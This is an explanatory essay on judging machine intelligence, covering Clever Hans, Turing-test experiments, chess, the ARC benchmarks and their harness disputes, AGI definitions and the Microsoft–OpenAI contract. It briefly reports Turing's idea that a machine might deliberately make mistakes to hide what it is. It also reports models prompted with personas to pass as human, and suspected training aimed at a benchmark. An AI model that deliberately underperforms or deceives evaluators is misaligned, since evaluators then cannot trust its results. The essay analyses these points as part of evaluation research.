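Bystanders, as well as the questioner, had to be unaware of the answer. In one series Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 out of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, had known the answers for those four.

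Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst tested how by fitting him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 when he could not. (Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* links these figures to whether von Osten knew the answer, but they come from the blinder trials.) Calling out "Wrong" while Hans was tapping rarely distracted him, so he was unlikely to be relying on sound.

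Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and body slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Observers with stopwatches found that the horse moved about half a second after the man. Questioners made these movements without meaning to, and so did Pfungst. Once he understood them, he could make Hans tap any number he liked without asking a question.

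Honest and knowledgeable people had been watching Hans for months before this. The zoologist Karl Möbius announced in a newspaper that the horse could count and calculate. Schillings, an explorer and zoologist, came as a sceptic and changed his mind when he got correct answers himself. His change of mind impressed other people, since he had no reason to cheat and von Osten charged no admission. A professional trainer was confident of finding signals, but gave up after looking for them.

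These observers were mostly looking for a trick. In September 1904 a group of 13 men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, investigated whether anybody was deliberately helping the horse. They reported that nobody was, and that they had found no familiar kind of unintentional signal. Many newspaper readers took this to mean that Hans could think, which the group had not said. Stumpf later admitted he had not believed a horse could see movements that a circus manager missed.

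Hans's admirers also claimed that when a questioner didn't know the answer, the horse sensed his ignorance, lost respect for him and played the fool. This could have been true of a very clever horse, but it meant that the trials most likely to expose their mistake never counted against Hans. Von Osten was furious with Hans for failing the blinder tests, but the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as ever.

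More observers would not have helped, because averaging cancels only unrelated mistakes and everyone who came to the courtyard saw the same performance with the same hidden signal. They correctly concluded that the answers came from someone who could do arithmetic, but misidentified who it was.

Pfungst could show that Hans was unable to read, count or add without defining intelligence, because nobody disputed that 14 is the wrong answer when the card shows an 8. Whether Hans was intelligent is a separate question. He had learned to earn carrots by responding to movements that experienced trainers could not see, and nobody had intended to teach him that. Someone who defines intelligence as Bingham did, as the ability to solve new problems, might give Hans some credit for it.

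### Turing's game

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, proposed a test for machines that also relies on human observers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered whether machines can think, but declined to start by defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions had to reflect how people normally use the words, we would have to answer the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with another.

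The new question is about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers mostly use now, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and must say which is the person. Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, and the interrogator may ask about anything from sonnets to chess.

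Turing replaced a definition with a procedure, as Bridgman had done for length. But Turing's game ends with an interrogator's opinion about who is human, rather than a number read off a tape measure. The interrogator doesn't have to judge intelligence at all.

Turing saw that a machine could fail his imitation game by being too good at arithmetic. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the article he explains that a machine could make mistakes deliberately so that its speed and accuracy don't give it away. He also accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike ours, but he was interested in the machines that succeed.

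Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often treat this as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was only a forecast, so anyone who runs the imitation game has to decide what counts as passing.

### ELIZA, GPT-4.5 and the judges

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run Turing's game several times. They usually include ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules and often just turns the user's statements into questions. It is a check on the judges, who should find it easy to spot.

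Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran the test online with members of the public. Judges took GPT-4, given the best instructions the researchers had found, to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people to be human in 66%. The test did not measure general ability, since ELIZA scored 22% and GPT-3.5 only 20%, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer code and ELIZA could not.

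In these games each judge talked to one partner. Jones and Bergen (2024) used the same arrangement, with five-minute conversations, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. At these rates, judges would be right in about 57% of conversations if half their partners were people and half were GPT-4.

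Their next experiment, which they released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, was closer to Turing's design. Dolan (2026) describes it in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at once for five minutes, then decided which was human. Some systems received only an instruction saying that they were in a Turing test. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang.

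With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they did see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They agreed with each other more often than if they had guessed at random, but were right less often. This is the clearest example in these studies of judges agreeing without being accurate.

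Most judges made small talk, asking about the other party's day, opinions and feelings. They tended to think the other party was human if it made typos, didn't know things, or answered directly without sounding formal. These cues were sensible when they were rare in programs, but a model can now produce all of them on request.

As with Hans, part of the success may belong to people, in this case those who wrote the persona. Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may be less good at working out what that requires. An experiment in Finland partly answered him. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had a language model write the imitator's instructions, gave them to ChatGPT 5.2 and ran the game in Finnish. They expected the model to fail, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.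 In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided.

The judges often relied on language, and when they did, they made more wrong identifications than right ones. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier studies, where one person pretended to belong to another's social group, language had been the best cue. Questions about what language models can and cannot do worked better, but judges asked them less often.

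The Finnish result is weaker than it looks, though. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is an easy standard to meet in a small experiment. With 36 games, judges whose true accuracy was 65% would produce a non-significant result more than half the time. The model also had access to the rough length of the human's answer and matched it, which removed one possible clue. The researchers acknowledge that other versions of the Turing test have had different results.

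In their own, larger replication, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants and extended the conversations to 15 minutes. Dolan reports that judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time may have helped judges spot ELIZA, but it did not enable them to identify the newer systems.

Other formats have produced mixed results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) had 17 people and 19 language models talk in mixed groups where every participant was also a judge, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. Judges do better with speech, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026) they classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and several classified most dialogues as human.

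### Practice, controls and the answer key

Judges may improve with practice. In the 2023 online game, people who had played more often and people who knew more about language models were better at detecting AI. This doesn't prove that practice helps, because players who are good at a game may play it more. But it is plausible, since a player who learns that she was wrong can stop trusting the cue that fooled her. Having many judges doesn't make up for a lack of practice. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

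People rarely get such feedback about intelligence in everyday life. Someone who decides at a party that a stranger is brilliant will probably never see the stranger's test score. Von Osten got plenty of feedback, but he had an excuse for every failure. To learn from the failures, he needed to agree beforehand which results would count against the horse. He also needed somebody to vary the conditions, because watching Hans more attentively in the usual ones taught people nothing, even after Schillings had told them what to look for.

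The experimenter in Turing's game knows who the human is, so the judges' answers can be checked with certainty. That is a better standard than an IQ score, but it tests how well judges recognise humans rather than intelligence. The instructions in the Finnish experiment even told the model that its aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to seem like an ordinary person. Bergen said the traits that convinced his judges were not the mathematical and logical kind of intelligence he thought Turing had in mind.

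Passing the Turing test may still require some sort of intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss it as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires. But philosophers have imagined a machine that passes without intelligence, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Pass rates can't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

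Jones and Bergen could have asked their judges whether the student or the machine was more intelligent. A judge who had correctly identified the machine might still have called it more intelligent because it knew more than the student. Another might have chosen the student, on the grounds that the machine only predicts words. The experimenters knew which one was the student, but they could not have marked either answer right or wrong.

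## Why have tests of machine intelligence been rejected after machines passed them?

AI researchers have often hoped to avoid relying on anyone's opinion by testing machines on a task with an undisputed result, such as a game of chess. They expected that only an intelligent machine could succeed. After a machine succeeded, most observers decided that the task had never required intelligence.

### Chess

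In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

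Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997, examining roughly 200 million positions a second, but it could not talk about poetry. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping wings.

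### Stewartian convictions

In *Computational Modeling and Consciousness* (2023), Bridewell and Isaac wrote that "Stewartian convictions", named after Justice Stewart, drive progress in AI. A system meets a criterion for intelligence, observers still see no intelligence in it, and they revise the criterion.

Bridewell and Isaac start their history with *Computers & Thought*, a 1963 collection that described programs for playing chess, proving theorems, answering questions in English and recognising handwriting. Researchers later found that a computer could do some of these tasks by mechanical search while being useless at everything else, so they stopped treating success at the tasks as sufficient evidence of intelligence. The field split into specialities with their own measures of progress. Reading handwriting became pattern recognition, for example, and problem solving became automated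 planning. Bridewell and Isaac think large language models have brought back the general question of machine intelligence.

Someone who rejects a criterion after a machine meets it relies on a judgment that didn't come from the criterion, as Socrates did when he rejected a definition of justice. If she stops believing that beating the world chess champion is enough for intelligence, she must have been more confident that Deep Blue isn't intelligent than that the criterion was right. The pattern therefore fits the recognition view well, at least as a description of how people behave.

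Bridewell and Isaac compare this pattern of rejecting tests with a method they recommend for studying consciousness. In that method, if a model reproduces a behaviour, this shows that the behaviour isn't sufficient for consciousness. They credit the "naysayers" with advancing AI by identifying what each new system still lacks. But a researcher who applied this method to every success could never find out that a machine was intelligent, because each pass would count only against the test.

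Bridewell and Isaac's main recent example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence is AI with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability, though people disagree on the exact definition and threshold. According to Bridewell and Isaac, the researchers began with a vague definition of intelligence that mentioned reasoning, planning and learning from experience, then examined GPT-4 informally, confident that they would know intelligence when they saw it. They announced that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence", but stressed that it lacked planning, working memory and the ability to backtrack. Bridewell and Isaac read "sparks" as a positive way of saying that GPT-4 is not really intelligent. They add that the researchers later asked for abilities that their definition had left out, such as recognising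 fabrications and inconsistent reasoning.

This reading is only partly convincing. The starting definition included planning and reasoning, so GPT-4's weakness at them was a failure by the original standard. Recognising fabrications is a better example of a new requirement. The Microsoft researchers also described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of an AGI system, rather than denying that it was intelligent. They had never set a pass mark, so it is hard to say whether they raised the standard.

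### Three explanations

When people do raise the standard after a machine passes, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The test tracked intelligence only in humans.
- Developers optimised the system for the test.
- Critics moved the standard to protect a conclusion they already held.

Arithmetic is a simple example of an intelligence test that works only for humans. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can't do the other tasks. Its designers weren't trying to pass an intelligence test, so special preparation doesn't explain the result.

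Optimising for a test is more like memorising the examiner's route before a driving test. A learner who does this may pass and still be unable to drive anywhere else. The test was good until she found out the route, and the examiner can fix it by choosing another route.

To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare systems prepared for a test with systems that weren't, and give both the other tasks that people who do well on the test also tend to do well on. If even the unprepared systems pass the test but fail the other tasks, the test works only for humans. If the unprepared systems that pass also do well on the other tasks, and only the prepared ones do badly, then preparation made a valid test unreliable.

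The main evidence of whether critics have moved the standard is what they said before the result. A critic who wrote in advance that a pass would not be enough hasn't moved the standard by repeating it afterwards. Other useful checks are whether ordinary people meet a critic's new requirement and whether she can name any result that would change her mind. A critic who fails all these checks may still be right about the machine. For example, a biased supporter of Kasparov could correctly point out that Deep Blue did nothing except play chess.

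Hofstadter dropped chess as a criterion for intelligence when a machine came close to meeting it, which is less suspicious than it looks because anyone could check his reason. He had predicted that a champion program would have other abilities too, and Deep Blue had none. Chess is also a fairly weak sign of intelligence in people. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies in 2016 and found that chess skill correlated at only about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The best explanation for why chess was rejected as a test is that chess skill tracked intelligence only in humans, and not very closely.

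### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test efficient learning, are a better-documented case than chess because their designers published what they expected. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run competitions on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each new version as a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed.

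In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% in late 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The second version, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

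The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that optimisation explains some of these gains. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. Testers gave it the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

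Gemini had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material, though the slip doesn't show how much this raised its score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is a stronger sign that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require broad ability, because the model is thousands of times smaller than the leading language models.

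### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. In one game, set in a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do, what is dangerous and what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player's reading and culture would matter as little as possible.

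The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. A player who tries everything at random may eventually finish a level but will score badly. This fits Chollet's view of intelligence, since a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience. But thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so a machine that reasons at length before each move can score as well as a person who moves at once.

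ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record when it gets too long. The choice of harness mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

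ARC Prize did not originally report adapter results. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer could use. Some journalists then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too.

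It is unclear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. A human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the adapter gives Astra a kind of memory that every human player already had. The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

Later models show the same gap:

| System | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
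|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best Standard score Faisal reported in December was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results page lists the same model at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize said that Astra had cleared the bar set by ARC-AGI-3, but that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It explained that the test's games are narrow, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

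The record mostly clears ARC Prize of moving the standard. It says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and *ARC-AGI-3* had called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions. In September, ARC Prize conceded that it had been wrong to expect machines to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median for people who completed the level, so Astra was beating a typical successful player. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

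The publicity was less careful. Semafor reported at the launch that, according to the foundation, the test would warn when true AGI arrived, so a reader who remembered that in September could fairly feel misled. But in the same report Chollet said only that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize did call Astra's result meaningful progress.

Optimisation is harder to rule out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several purpose-built systems at 99% or 100% in July on the public games, which anyone can download. The best model had then reached only about 30% on the games ARC Prize keeps semi-private. Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, so its developers could not have achieved them simply by preparing it for the public ones, but they could have trained it on many similar games. Testing Astra on other unfamiliar tasks would help,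 because a model that had only learned to play ARC-like games should do much worse on them. Results on one version of ARC have been a poor guide to results on the next. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

There is also some doubt about whether the low scores in March reflected poor reasoning. The designers wanted to test reasoning and tried to keep perception easy, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. People see at a glance that some coloured cells form a wall, while a language model may have to find the wall in a list of 4,096 numbers. If this was a large part of the difficulty, the test was partly measuring perception in machines, and the early scores exaggerated the gap in intelligence between machines and people.

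Designers who look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI will get low AI scores at first, because they chose the tasks that way. A low score on a new version shows that a gap exists somewhere, but it is little evidence of how much else the machines can't do. When o3's scores came out in 2024, Chollet proposed an end point for the series, writing that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

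ARC-AGI-4 may show whether the foundation keeps to this rule. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 to test whether machines can create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do the tasks easily, the rule still applies. But if the tasks require invention that most people never manage, a machine could fail them and still be as intelligent as a typical person. Anyone who denied that the machine was AGI because it failed would be changing the standard.

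### Ten abilities at once

Some researchers avoid depending on a single test by scoring many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities separately, taken mainly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to decades of human test scores. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

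Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the total is a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new from one day to the next.

Google DeepMind published a different list of ten faculties in March 2026. The Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", Huxiu, 2026) gives them as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. DeepMind's researchers proposed comparing a system with ordinary people on each faculty separately to produce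 a profile. They described current models as uneven, better than most people at mathematics but worse at learning from new experience or reading a social situation. They also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that most lacked good ones.

A system's profile and its average score can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a machine does better than 95% of people on eight faculties but better than only 5% on learning and social cognition. Its average is (8 × 95 + 2 × 5)/10, or 77, which looks well above the typical person. But the profile shows that almost everyone does better than the machine on two faculties, so somebody who thinks AGI must at least match ordinary people at everything would say that it falls short.

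Publishing such a list in advance makes it harder to move the standard later. But both lists describe human abilities, so they may have the same weakness as chess. Factor analysis finds abilities from differences between people, so it can't find one that everybody has to the same degree. For example, intelligence tests don't check whether people invent the titles of books they claim to have read, because few people do so by accident. Language models do it often enough that users need to know. *Sparks* added recognising fabrications to its requirements late, but with good reason.

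### One model, many verdicts

In September 2026, after two technology executives had declared that AGI was here, the AGI Society assessed Astra against the tests researchers had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither executive had specified a definition or threshold, and stated that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Some of the proposed tests are games or exams, while others are closer to everyday life. To pass Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

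Astra's results vary so much that any judgment of its intelligence depends on the choice of test. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who thinks hard mathematics requires general intelligence would be impressed, but an employer who wants to automate office work might not be.

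Astra had no direct result on several proposed tests. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for. It was stricter about a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A more capable OpenAI model had produced the proof, and the Society pointed out that one system's abilities are not necessarily another's. The same caution applies to the earlier GPT models, though it would be surprising if Astra had lost their ability to hold a conversation.

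Huxiu argues that disagreements like these would have ended if AGI had really arrived. This assumes that AGI would be a clear case. But Huxiu describes four incompatible definitions in use, including OpenAI's, which concerns economically valuable work, and Chollet's, which concerns learning. A machine could meet one and not the others, and people would then keep arguing even if they agreed about everything it could do.

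### A definition in a contract

For some years, a large amount of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later raised its commitment to $13 billion, in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology under the contract if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, but the contract did not clearly define AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to recognise AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to delay recognising it.

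*The Information* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI in 2023, requiring systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This resembles an operational definition, and profit can be measured more reliably than judges can recognise intelligence. But it is a strange definition of intelligence, because a mediocre system with no competitors might qualify and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might never do so.

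In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest, but the experts would still have had to decide what counted as AGI. Less now depended on their decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. OpenAI was still due to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft when the panel confirmed AGI.

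According to Huxiu, the companies said in February 2026 that the definition and procedure were unchanged, then removed the AGI conditions in April. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI. Brennan had wanted booksellers to know in advance what the law forbade. Investors similarly want to know in advance when their rights will end, which they can learn from a fixed date but could not from the $100 billion threshold or the panel.

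## Do clear cases suffice to show that a machine is intelligent?

Without an accepted definition or test of AGI, people could still compare machines with things that everybody agrees are intelligent. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in *Nature*, makes this comparison and concludes that current language models already have general intelligence.

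The four are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Leon Bergen is not Benjamin Bergen, who ran Turing tests with Cameron Jones at the same university, and Eddy Keming Chen is not the Chen who compared six definitions using Carnap's criteria.

### The argument in six steps

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They treat this only as a starting point, and try to work out the concept from actual and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". Their argument goes roughly like this:

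1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. People can tell clear cases of it from clear non-cases, such as a pocket calculator, without an exact threshold.
3. People decide that other humans have it by observing their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
4. The same kind of evidence should count when the candidate is a machine.
5. Current language models supply at least as much of this evidence as individual humans do.
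6. So, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the expert level. They don't require the superhuman level for intelligence, because hardly any humans reach it and we still call the rest intelligent.

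The tiers are meant to stop people from demanding more of machines than of each other. Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a brain that works like ours.

Philosophers debated the article in the comments on two blog posts, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Most objections concern one of the first five steps.

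### One ability or several

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They acknowledge that some people deny this but set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have made the same assumption. He points out that Turing's 1950 article asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

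The conclusion is worded to hold even if no human has general intelligence, since language models could then match humans without having any. It holds up less well if intelligence exists but is several things. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that intelligence is one thing. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly calls human-level intelligence a "tangle of related things" and says that the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

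Suppose that exploring new possibilities and efficiently using what one already knows are separate abilities, and that young children are better at exploring while adults are better at using what they know. Then there would be no single "human level" for a machine to reach, and we could only compare the machine with children and with adults on each ability.

Chen and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, though at different levels and with different profiles, and that machines should be judged with the same flexibility. But they don't say how strange a profile can be before it no longer counts as general intelligence. A pocket calculator also has a profile, with one very high score and zeros everywhere else, and they are sure it doesn't qualify.

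### Between the clear cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases as well as clear ones. For example, noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. But these clear cases don't help us decide whether it is night twenty minutes after sunset, even if we know the time of sunset to the second. A government can pick a time after which drivers must use headlights, but it could just as sensibly have picked one ten minutes later.

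Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence is vague in this way. They write that it has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. This is a good answer to someone who refuses to call anything intelligent without a threshold. But to show that language models are on the intelligent side of the borderline region, Chen and colleagues also need a reason to group the models with the clear cases.

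If intelligence were a single scale, clear cases would suffice. Someone 190 centimetres tall is clearly tall, so someone 195 centimetres tall is too. With several scales, this reasoning still works if the machine does at least as well as some clear case on every scale that matters. But language models do much better than most people on some scales and much worse on others. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

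Chen and colleagues can reply that some of these scales don't matter, and they use cases to show which. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it, so intelligence doesn't require the ability to move. People would also call an alien intelligent if it only talked to us by radio. The Oracle of Delphi answered only when somebody asked it a question, so a system doesn't need to set its own goals. On Daily Nous, David Duffy makes a similar point about memory. He compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and does not think such deficits show a lack of general intelligence.

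Each of these cases is fairly persuasive, but each removes only one or two features and leaves the rest. Hawking could hardly move, but he had his own goals and remembered what he had learned. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome forgets conversations but still wants things and finds her way around a kitchen. Even if intelligence can survive the loss of any one feature, it doesn't follow that it can survive the loss of several at once. The letter patterns that Rosch and Mervis used have the same property. A category can include ABC, BCD, ABD and ACD, so that no letter is essential, and still exclude something that has only A.

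Of these cases, the oracle lacks the most and is the least secure. A commenter on Leiter Reports objected that the Greeks thought a god was behind the oracle, so it had purposes of its own even though it waited for questions. Nobody has met an oracle of the kind Chen and colleagues describe, so people may be less sure what to say about it than about Einstein.

Will Conner pointed out that the alien on the radio might show that a being without a body can be intelligent, but the article's argument requires it to be *generally* intelligent. Daniel Story added that by the article's starting definition, a system has to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The alien might fail that definition. Story was puzzled that Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans, when their own definition takes humans as the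 standard.

The philosopher Edward Feser demands an account of what intelligence is. If he means that nobody can call anything intelligent without one, then people could not even call Einstein intelligent, and Geach's answer to Socrates applies. But the demand is more reasonable for new kinds of thing, such as machines. Chen and colleagues have to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have, and they can't do that from a list of intelligent humans.

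### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. It would pass Turing's test as well as any person, but Block thought it had no intelligence because it only looks things up.

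Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the interrogator sends 100 messages and has only ten sensible choices for each. The machine would need to store at least 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

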